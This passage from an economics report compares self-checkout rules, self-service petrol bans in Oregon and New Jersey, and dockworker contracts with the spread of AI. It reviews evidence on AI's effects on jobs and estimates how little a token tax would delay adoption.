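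Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, describes a city memo of 21 August 2026 based on a survey of managers and company representatives from 13 affected establishments. Ten had closed self-checkout completely, and the other three had restricted it. The local chamber of commerce had thought that shops might reopen the machines once they had worked out the details.

The managers complained of longer queues and the risk of lawsuits. They also found the 15-item limit confusing, because pieces of fruit and bottle deposits can each count as an item. Some companies said they would consider the rules when deciding whether to open more shops in the city.

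The imaginary shop from earlier shows why closing the machines can be attractive. It has four machines and one attendant, and gains $1,200 a week from self-checkout after paying for extra shrink. The Long Beach ratio would require a second attendant, who would cost $2,240 a week at $20 an hour if the shop is open 16 hours a day. The shop could avoid this by switching off one machine, but it would still have to follow the rules on locked goods and the 15-item limit.

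If the shop closed all four machines and brought back the 160 hours of cashiers' work, it would lose its $1,200. If it closed them and hired nobody, it would save $2,000 a week in shrink and could move its attendant to a till, but customers would queue for longer. The shop would then lose money only if enough of them went elsewhere.

The ordinance allows shops to close self-checkout. Derek Smith, political director of the union's local branch, told the Long Beach Post that the law "does not require them to keep self-checkout open", though he hoped shops would put more people on the tills.

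Some shops may have added staff. Several operators told the city they now had more staff around the checkouts, and union representatives said their members had a lighter workload, service had improved and shops were safer. But the survey results don't include the number of jobs or paid hours, and a shop can staff its checkouts by moving people from the deli counter. If each of the 19 shops had added one person for 16 hours a day, the ordinance would have created about 53 full-time jobs. The true figure could be much lower, and finding it would require payroll records from before and after the change.

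The survey also can't show whether theft fell. Closing the machines removes the losses that happen at them, but a ban would do the same, and the ordinance has worked like a ban for most of the shops surveyed.

### Other cities

Two other Californian cities passed similar ordinances in 2026. Santa Ana requires one employee for every three machines. City of Santa Ana's *Self-Service Checkout Operations* (2026) lists theft, safety and customer service as the reasons and does not mention protecting jobs.

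Costa Mesa's ordinance has the same ratio, according to the local union and *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026), but the city's online summary does not list it. The City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* gives shops 15 days to fix a problem before anyone can sue and commits the council to reviewing the law's effects in 2027.

San Francisco may be next to regulate self-checkout. A proposal from October 2026 would require one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance*). An Oregon measure to limit each shop to two machines never reached the ballot, according to Rosenquist and Stilley.

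### Rhode Island's law

Rhode Island passed the first statewide self-checkout law in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sources conflict on its main rule. The UFCW describes a ratio of one worker for every three self-checkout machines, while Payments Dive, a trade publication, reports that shops must assign those workers to the self-checkout area.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) requires a shop to have at least one "manual checkout station", a till where a person scans, bags and takes payment, open for every three self-checkout machines in operation. An employee must have no other duties while watching the machines, so that person can't also count as the cashier. The law does not set a minimum number of people to watch the machines.

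The Long Beach and Rhode Island rules differ more in what staff do than in how many a shop needs. With six self-checkout machines running, a Long Beach shop needs two people watching them and one cashier. A Rhode Island shop needs two cashiers, plus a third person if it wants someone to watch the machines. With twelve machines, both shops would need five people, but Rhode Island's would have four cashiers and Long Beach's could have just one. Rhode Island's version is better for customers who need or prefer a cashier.

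The ratio does not apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., or during emergencies and severe weather alerts. It may change little at busy times, when many supermarkets already have several tills open, and is more likely to matter on a quiet weekday morning. Even then, a shop can comply by switching off some machines, because only machines in operation count towards the ratio.

#### Aims and penalties

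Unlike the council in Long Beach, Rhode Island's politicians openly said they wanted to protect jobs. Representative Megan Cotter, one of the bill's sponsors, called self-checkout "a jobs issue" and said shops used it to cut staff and hours, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). The other main aim was to help customers who struggle with the machines, especially older and disabled people.

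A shop gets a written warning for its first violation. After that, each day's fine is four hours' pay at the rate of its best-paid hourly clerk. At $20 an hour, the fine is $80, while paying a cashier from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. would cost $240. The law caps fines at $500 a day, but the cap would apply only if the best-paid clerk earned more than $125 an hour.

However, a shop can't keep paying the small fine instead of hiring a cashier. If it still hasn't complied 30 days after receiving notice, it also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Employees and customers can complain to the labour department, but unlike in Long Beach, they can't sue over staffing.

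#### The case against the law

Grocers argued that the law would force them to schedule cashiers when there was no work for them. Shaw's and Star Market's *Self-Checkout Legislation* (2026) says 60% to 65% of the company's transactions go through self-checkout and about 25% through staffed tills. The company says the machines have not led it to cut headcount and that it has added staff to handle online orders.

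If that is right, the law has fewer jobs to protect than its sponsors believe. But headcount includes everyone in the shop, so it can stay the same while cashiers lose hours. According to figures quoted in a California State Senate press release, the number of cashiers in grocery shops fell by 2.4% between 2019 and 2023, while the total number of workers in those shops grew by 4.4%. If cashier jobs had grown at the same rate as the total, there would have been about 7% more cashiers in 2023 than there were. That gap includes the effects of online shopping, so a law on self-checkout could close only part of it.

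Bromberg (2026), in *Senate Bill 2342*, objected on behalf of the state's food retailers that shops would have to take staff away from the deli, bakery and shelves, and called the bill "in fact a ban on self-checkout". But he was describing a stricter version, which would have required a cashier and a supervisor for every two machines. The proposals have become milder over time. According to Legal Newsline, a 2023 bill would have required a staffed till for each machine and allowed at most eight machines.

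Small shops may find even the final version difficult. Tracy Anthony of Clements Marketplace, an independent grocer, wrote that the business had not cut checkout staff after installing self-checkout machines. She expected to have to close some machines whenever cashiers called in sick, which would make customers wait longer.

Bromberg's other complaint was that the law covers grocers but not their competitors. The law applies only to businesses that earn most of their income from groceries, which include food, most drinks and household items such as detergent. Legal Newsline says that Walmart and Target are covered, but the law does not name them, so coverage depends on whether each company earns most of its income from groceries.

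This restriction makes the law poorly suited to protecting cashiers. It regulates food shops, which have lost hardly any cashiers nationally since 2019, and exempts many general merchandise shops, which have lost the most.

### Petrol pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

Evidence from petrol stations covers a much longer period. In 1968, 23 American states banned drivers from filling their own tanks. By 1992, drivers bought nearly 80% of the country's petrol at self-service pumps, and only New Jersey and Oregon still had a ban, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). New Jersey introduced its ban in 1949. Oregon followed in 1951, to improve safety and protect jobs, according to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*.

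#### How many jobs the bans kept

The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) compared Oregon with neighbouring Washington, which allowed self-service. Oregon's petrol stations employed 9,810 people. If they had employed as many per resident as Washington's, they would have had 7,403 workers, which is 2,407 fewer, or about a quarter less.

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) found a similar effect nationally in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, which used census data on American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992. Self-service stations had about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than otherwise similar full-service stations.

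The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts service attendants, a group that includes people at boatyards as well as petrol stations. The last column of the table shows how many attendants each state would have had if their share of jobs there had matched the national share.

| State | Attendants, May 2020 | Attendants, May 2023 | Number at the national share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 10,180 | 8,910 | 2,560 |
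| Oregon | 6,990 | 5,950 | 1,190 |

On these figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, New Jersey had about 6,300 extra attendants in 2023 and Oregon about 4,800. These estimates probably overstate the number of jobs kept, because a self-service station may employ another cashier instead of an attendant. The comparison with Washington avoids this problem by counting everyone who works at a station. But it attributes the whole difference between the states to the ban, which may explain only part of it.

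#### What drivers paid

In January 2018, Oregon began allowing self-service petrol in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Vitor Melo compared daily prices at individual stations in those counties with prices in larger counties, where self-service was still banned, from 2016 to 2019. He found that allowing self-service lowered the price by 4.4 cents a gallon on average.

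The effect is about $29 a year for a driver who buys 656 gallons, the national average. Melo expects it to be larger in cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher. Still, the estimate is far below the 15 cents or more a gallon that a former head of New Jersey's petrol station association predicted. Johnson and Romeo found, using older data, that the bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon.

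Tax differences can outweigh the effect of a self-service ban on petrol prices. Supporters of the bans sometimes point out that petrol was cheaper in New Jersey and Oregon than in neighbouring states, but in 2011 Oregon's petrol tax was 6.5 cents a gallon lower than Washington's, more than enough to offset the cost of the ban.

If Oregon's drivers bought 1.5 billion gallons a year and paid 4.4 cents more for each, the extra cost was $66 million a year, or about $27,000 for each of the 2,407 jobs. That is close to an Oregon attendant's average annual pay, which was $34,800 in 2023. This estimate is rough because it combines a price effect from rural areas with a count of jobs from several years earlier.

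Compensating workers might have cost much less than keeping their jobs. Low-paid workers who lost full-time jobs in the study by Rose and Shem-Tov each lost a little over $40,000 over six years. In the same time, Oregon's drivers would have paid about $165,000 for each job kept. But for that money, drivers could also stay in the car while someone else filled the tank. Basker and colleagues note that statistics overstate how much self-service raised productivity, because customers now do the attendants' work without pay.

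Supporters of the bans also wanted to protect small petrol stations, but Johnson and Romeo found that the bans gave them little protection. The bans did slow the spread of stations combined with convenience stores.

#### How Oregon's ban ended

Oregon weakened its ban on self-service petrol because stations couldn't find enough attendants. The motoring organisation AAA heard from drivers who reached small towns at night and found nobody to sell them petrol, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2023). Station owners began pressing for overnight self-service in such places in 2015. The state later allowed self-service at all hours in rural counties.

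Laws requiring petrol stations to employ attendants did not ensure that people would take the jobs. Vacancies for attendants at Oregon's stations rose from 200 in 2017 to 596 in 2022, and employers described 93% of the 2022 vacancies as difficult to fill, according to Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024). The number of attendants in Oregon fell by 15% between May 2020 and May 2023, and by 12% in New Jersey, where every station still needed them.

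Some people did value the work. One attendant told Portland Monthly that the job had let him stop collecting cans for recycling, which he had done for the previous six years.

In 2023, Oregon allowed self-service petrol throughout the state. But stations in its most populous counties can use at most half their pumps for it and must still employ an attendant. They also have to charge the same price at both kinds of pump, so drivers who fill their own tanks get no discount. A branch of the UFCW wants to reverse the change because it believes self-service takes jobs away from the community.

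In 2015, New Jersey legislators proposed ending the state's ban on self-service petrol, but the state senate president blocked the proposal, according to Fortune (2023). After Oregon lifted its ban, New Jersey was the only state that still had one.

Economic models can support slowing automation while existing workers move to other jobs or retire, but both bans continued past that point. An attendant who was 20 when Oregon introduced its ban would have been 92 when the state relaxed it. By then the law was making stations hire new people for a job that most of the country had given up decades earlier, rather than helping anyone adjust to self-service pumps.

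### Automation at the docks

Unions can also slow automation through contracts. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, mainly over pay and automation. In February 2025, members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, approved a six-year contract that bans fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, such as some cranes for stacking containers, but must protect jobs when they do.

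It is hard to tell how many jobs this has kept, because port work also rises and falls with trade. The cost is uncertain too. Automated terminals have not always handled containers faster than ordinary ones, so employers may lose little by waiting. Port operators and shipping companies pay first, and can pass some of the cost on to importers and shoppers. The same contract raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour, a separate cost that employers would have to pay even if they automated nothing.

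The contract expires in September 2030. Employers can then ask for different terms, perhaps by offering something in return. Oregon's ban had no expiry date, and its supporters never had to negotiate to keep it.

In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union made a different bargain. It accepted new machinery, and employers shared the savings by paying about $5 million a year into a fund that protected existing workers' incomes and helped older ones retire early. This was closer to compensating workers than to slowing automation, and it did not preserve the jobs for the next generation. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach are now highly automated.

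Few cashiers could win either kind of contract, because customers can usually go to another shop when supermarket staff strike. A dock strike, by contrast, can stop much of a country's trade, and importers have few other ports to use.

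## How far does the lesson of self-checkout carry over to AI?

Self-checkout is a good guide to AI that passes work to customers or barely lowers costs, but a poor guide to AI in general. AI can do whole projects in many occupations, and its abilities are growing quickly. Its measured effect on jobs is still small and comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people.

### How much of the work the machine does

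A self-checkout machine does only part of a cashier's job, but AI can sometimes do a whole piece of work, from the brief to the finished product. The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance projects that would take a person several days, according to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). AI passes a project if its result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*), and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

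Even a system that fails most of the time can save money. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an attempt by AI costs $20, and the client pays someone $50 to check the result. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first raises the average cost to about $558. Trying AI first breaks even at 14%. At 41.3%, the rate reached thirteen months later, the average cost falls to about $364, a saving of 27%.

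The saving is also larger than at self-checkout, relative to the pay people lose. Freelancers earn about $207 less per project on average and checkers earn $50 more, so people lose $157 of paid work and the client saves $137. That is 87 cents for each dollar of lost pay. The imaginary shop gained 38 cents for each dollar its cashiers lost, even before it paid for the machines. This use of AI is therefore further from so-so automation, because the client has more money left to spend on other people's work. But the saving would disappear if checking each project cost $187 instead of $50.

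Work is easiest to check when the task has a clear right answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. Many office jobs also include work that can't be set out in a brief for a freelancer, such as calming an angry client or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan.

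### How many jobs it could reach

Cashiers hold about 2% of American jobs. The main office sectors (finance, information, and professional and business services) have 34 million, or 22%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). AI can't do all of the work in those sectors, but it can also do clerical work outside them, in hospitals, schools and factories.

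The consultancy McKinsey expects about 11 million American workers to need a new occupation over the next decade as theirs decline. Its report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast automation spreads and how it affects demand for labour. The estimate covers robots and other automation as well as AI. Spread evenly over ten years, the range is 600,000 to 1.6 million workers a year, or 30 to 80 times the expected yearly loss of cashier jobs.

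Even the top of that range is only one worker in 100 each year, well below the peak of one in 38 on the slower path in Levy Yeyati's model. The queue for retraining could still become a problem if most of the moves came within a few years or if they were difficult. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one worker in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

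### How fast it is spreading

A shop that wants self-checkout has to buy the machines and find room for them, but many businesses can start using AI with a subscription. They can also switch to a more capable system without installing new equipment, whereas a self-checkout machine does much the same work for as long as the shop keeps it.

Even so, most American firms do not use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used it from December 2025 to May 2026. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The share among firms with fewer than 20 employees had not changed significantly since December.

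Counting firms understates how many workers AI reaches, because large firms employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a more detailed Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. This time retail is among the lagging sectors, according to a National Academies summary of the survey.

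The S-shaped curve in Levy Yeyati's model gives a rough idea of the speed. In July 2026, 21.7% of firms used AI, up from 17.7% in January, according to an analysis of Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. If every firm eventually uses AI, the speed of adoption, *κ*, is:

*κ = [ln(0.217 ÷ 0.783) − ln(0.177 ÷ 0.823)] ÷ 0.5 = 0.51 a year*

At that speed, adoption takes about nine years (*ln 81 ÷ κ*) to go from 10% to 90%. The table shows the same calculation for two measures in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

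| Measure | Start | End | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 5.7% | 9.6%, a year later in 2025 | 8 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.7%, January 2026 | 21.7%, July 2026 | 9 |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 33%, August 2024 | 41%, November 2025 | 16 |

The first two rows come from the same survey, but the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so the jump from about 10% to 18% late that year does not mean that AI use almost doubled.

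All three rates are slower than Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year path, and the one for workers is slightly slower than his 14.6-year path. All three are still much faster than the spread of self-checkout. But these surveys measure use, not displacement. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user, though nobody loses work. A firm that already uses AI could replace a whole department without changing the figures.

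### What has happened to jobs so far

Most of the evidence suggests that AI's effects have begun with office jobs that companies decide not to advertise. This is harder to see than self-checkout, where shoppers can see the machines that stand where cashiers used to work.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (revised August 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP for millions of Americans up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The 19% is a gap between the two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if employment had grown from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations, the gap would mean that it had fallen from 100 to about 89 in the exposed ones.

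Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from less hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they mostly use it to help with tasks, employment was flat or rising.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. 冷眸 (2026), a writer for the Chinese website Huxiu, adds that the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the calculation allows for each firm's overall hiring. This applies to the widely quoted figure of 16%, which comes from such a calculation in the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper.

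*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that some of the divergence began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings early, descriptive signs, not proof that AI caused the gap. They found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy.

Other studies find a similar pattern. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, published in 2025 and since updated, compares American occupations in the first halves of 2023 and 2026. In occupations whose exposure to AI had increased by one standard deviation more, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, but their unemployment rate did not rise. Total employment in these occupations fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change. Under-30s hold about a quarter of these jobs, so their losses alone would account for a fall of that size.

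Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

Employment in exposed jobs can fall without raising unemployment if young people study for longer or find other work, as young women did when telephone exchanges became automatic. Some may still earn less or start their careers later.

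Evidence from Europe also suggests that AI is reducing hiring rather than causing layoffs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that since the end of 2022, French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. The paper also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for falling employment among people early in their careers.

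If AI is not the main reason for the rise in young graduates' unemployment, remote work could be part of the explanation. McKinsey reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think remote work accounts for much of the rise, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign of higher graduate unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* mainly blames a low rate of hiring.

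### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* gives the largest estimate of the loss. It is a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that Gina Raimondo co-founded to help workers change careers. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

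The figure of 1.5 million assumes that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have continued, which would have produced 33.4 million jobs instead of the 31.9 million that exist. The whole gap disappears if growth in office work would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 anyway. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

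AI is also unlikely to explain all of the decline in office jobs, given its timing. The main office sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022, when generative AI had barely reached most offices, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these sectors' output kept growing as their workforce shrank. If AI did cause much of the job loss, it is raising productivity considerably.

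The clearest link to AI in the report is a small drop in the share of job advertisements for entry-level work. In industries that use AI widely, that share was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US has some interest in showing that workers need its help, but its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), which have little to gain from exaggerating the harm.

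### Why employers' explanations are weak evidence

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the layoffs that American employers attribute to AI. The count could be too high if chief executives who hired too many people in 2021 prefer to tell investors that AI has made their companies more efficient, or too low if others avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff and customers. Some companies also cut jobs to pay for investment in AI, or because they wrongly expect it to do the work well.

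A layoff can also have several causes. If a company loses a big client, closes a team of ten and gives the remaining work to AI, it could truthfully blame either the lost client or the AI. Above all, layoff announcements leave out the jobs that companies never advertise.

Surveys of workers have similar problems. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. If the 3% held across all 159 million American jobs, it would mean nearly five million lost. But that estimate comes from fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go, and it too leaves out graduates whom nobody hired.

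### Will adoption be slow anyway?

Tawil sorts opinion on AI and work into three camps, the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited". The first two disagree mainly about pace. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about ten years, because they think it will soon be able to do most of the tasks and will cost less than staff. The patient expect this to take several decades. They argue that AI can't yet do many long and complex projects, that it makes unpredictable mistakes, and that organisations change slowly. The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes, so the pace worries them less.

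The patient camp's first argument has become much weaker since Tawil's paper came out in April 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17% then, about a tenth of today's. The other two arguments have held up better. If AI is right 99% of the time, somebody may still have to check all its work to find the 1% that is wrong. Factories took more than forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign them.

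Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI's abilities will continue to improve quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would transform the economy over decades.

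However, AI can spread before old organisations change, because people can build new ones around it. Tawil cites an experiment in which start-ups randomly chosen for training in AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Suppose an accounting firm needs ten years to reorganise, but a new competitor with a tenth of the staff takes most of its clients in three. The firm's accountants would then lose their jobs over three years instead of ten. Supermarket cashiers were safer from this, because a new chain would have needed shops and people to fill the shelves.

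#### What deliberate slowing would add

If adoption is slow already, delaying it further protects fewer people but still postpones the benefits. In Levy Yeyati's model, about three times as many displaced workers leave the labour force permanently on the fast path as on the slow one. A law to slow AI can prevent little of that harm if displacement is as gradual as the 16-year estimate suggests, but it could prevent much more if the true figure is nearer five years.

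Automation can also arrive suddenly in one place while spreading slowly across the country, as it did for many telephone operators. A company could close a call centre in a week while most firms are still testing AI. Slowing adoption everywhere would do little for the call centre's staff, who need notice or a gradual change at their own workplace.

Some of the existing obstacles are deliberate too. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms and political opposition among the obstacles to AI. Licensing rules limit what it can do in medicine, law and finance, but secretaries and call-centre workers have no such protection. The present rules therefore slow AI mainly where workers are well paid and have savings, and do little for most of the clerical workers who are poorly placed to adapt. A new restriction on AI in clerical work would add more protection than another rule for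 doctors or lawyers.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can allow time to influence how people use a technology, but they object when the goal becomes keeping things as they are. Their example is people who resist self-driving cars even though, they say, the cars are safer than human drivers.

### Which uses of AI resemble self-checkout

Customer service is probably the closest match to self-checkout. When a company replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, customers may have to describe the fault, read suggested answers and try the repairs themselves. Like the shop, the company saves wages but has little reason to consider the time its customers lose. The remaining staff get the cases the chatbot could not solve, often from people who are already annoyed. But a chatbot that solves the problem at midnight, with no queue, is much better than so-so automation. According to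 Tawil, even many people in the patient camp expect customer-service jobs to decline significantly within fifteen years.

Supervising AI can also resemble supervising self-checkout. If one employee reviews the work of ten AI agents, the savings depend on how often the agents make mistakes and how quickly the employee notices. An employer that gives one reviewer too many agents, as many shops give one attendant too many self-checkout machines, could save on wages at first and then lose money to mistakes.

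Software and legal drafting are less like self-checkout. AI can lower their cost far more than self-checkout lowers the cost of groceries, so customers may buy much more of them. The economist David Autor, whom Tawil quotes, thinks demand for computer code "appears almost limitless". Tawil is less sure about legal work, since halving the cost of lawyers may not lead companies to go to court twice as often. These jobs also differ from a cashier's in that beginners learn by doing the tasks that AI does best.

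Other uses of AI don't displace anyone. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer takes no work from one by asking AI about an eviction notice. A ban on AI legal advice would leave that tenant without help and create no work for lawyers.

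## How could AI adoption be slowed, and would the methods work?

Small taxes on AI would hardly slow its adoption, because AI is getting cheaper quickly. Laws that require a person to do the work can delay AI much longer, but existing ones cover few workers. A government that wants to slow only the replacement of workers also has to find out where AI is replacing them, which is harder than finding out who uses AI.

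### Slowing replacement, not AI

The Brookings framework divides policies on AI and work into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation to give people time to adjust. "Steers" encourage workers to enter less vulnerable occupations, and employers to choose AI that helps their staff. "Buffers", such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. "Shifts" change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week.

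Measures to slow automation restrict the replacement of workers, not all use of AI. Under such a rule, a college could let its lecturers use AI to write exercises and mark homework, but could not run a course without a lecturer.

Brookings also argues that the difficulty of changing how organisations work has been the main obstacle to job losses so far, ahead of the price of AI, labour law and workers' bargaining power. If that is right, a tax that makes AI slightly more expensive would not address the main thing holding companies back.

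### Taxes on tokens

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests a token tax, a tax on the units of text or data that a firm's AI systems process. The rate would start low and rise gradually. Rajan objects that the tax system favours AI over workers, because American employers pay social security contributions for each worker but not for AI. He doesn't want to hold back AI in general.

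Rajan would combine the tax with a credit for training workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year that the worker stays employed, and the government could let companies use it only against their token tax. Suppose a company owes $90,000 a year in token tax and has earned $180,000 in credits by training 30 people. If all 30 stay employed, its tax falls by $60,000 a year for three years. The company therefore saves $2,000 a year for each worker it keeps, which might change a close decision about whether to lay someone off but would rarely outweigh the worker's salary.

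A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax large AI companies instead of their customers. Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced it in August. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services. These rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

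If a company charges full price for its tokens, the 3% tax on revenue is always larger than the token tax. The token tax applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, perhaps because the company gives many of them away.

The tax revenue would pay for new jobs in areas such as house-building and child care, according to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A 3% tax raises $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough for 60,000 jobs at $50,000 a year each.

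The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (June 2026) found little momentum behind AI bills in Congress, though the idea of taxing AI companies has some appeal outside the Democratic Party. Republican senator Josh Hawley called the idea "not bad". In Michigan, state senator Mallory McMorrow has called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships.

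Several other plans would raise money from AI without doing much to slow it. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust fund for workers, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. A one-time tax wouldn't make AI more expensive to use in later years, so employers would have little reason to delay adopting it.

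### Two weeks of progress

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company is willing to pay a 10% token tax, according to Osmonbekov. That sounds like a substantial tax, but it would not delay adoption for long. The cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the time it takes for falling costs to cancel out a tax is:

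*delay in years = ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(13)*

For a 10% tax, this gives a delay of 0.037 years, or about two weeks. If AI does a task for $1.00 today, the tax raises the cost to $1.10, but about two weeks later the cost including tax is back to $1.00. A company that would have replaced a worker today replaces them about two weeks from now.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The table shows how much difference the rate makes.

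| Yearly fall in the cost of AI | Delay from a 2% tax | Delay from a 10% tax | Tax needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 6 days | 30 days | 223% |
| 4.7-fold | 5 days | 22 days | 370% |
| 13-fold | 3 days | 14 days | 1,200% |
| 75-fold | 2 days | 8 days | 7,400% |

Even at the slowest rate of cost decline in the table, a 10% tax delays adoption by only a month. The economic models that favour taxes of this size assume much slower technical progress. In Lehr and Restrepo's paper, for example, machines took 22 years to become 30% cheaper than the workers they replaced. If the machines' cost fell steadily, a 10% tax would offset about six years of progress.

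Roodman and Bye measure what it costs for AI to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and they warn that this is an imperfect guide to what companies pay. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr, who co-wrote *Optimal Gradualism*, asked how much of the fall in that cost came from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors stopped covering those losses, prices could fall more slowly or even rise for a while.

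#### When tokens are a small part of the cost

Companies also pay to fit AI into their work, check its results and correct its mistakes. These costs fall more slowly than the price of tokens, but a token tax doesn't apply to them, so their slower fall doesn't make the tax's effect last longer.

Suppose that using AI for a clerk's job costs $4,000 a year in tokens and $36,000 in integration and checking. A 10% token tax would add $400, or 1% of the total. If the total cost falls by 20% a year, that decline would offset the tax in about 16 days. A year later, the same tokens might cost about $300, and the tax would be only $30.

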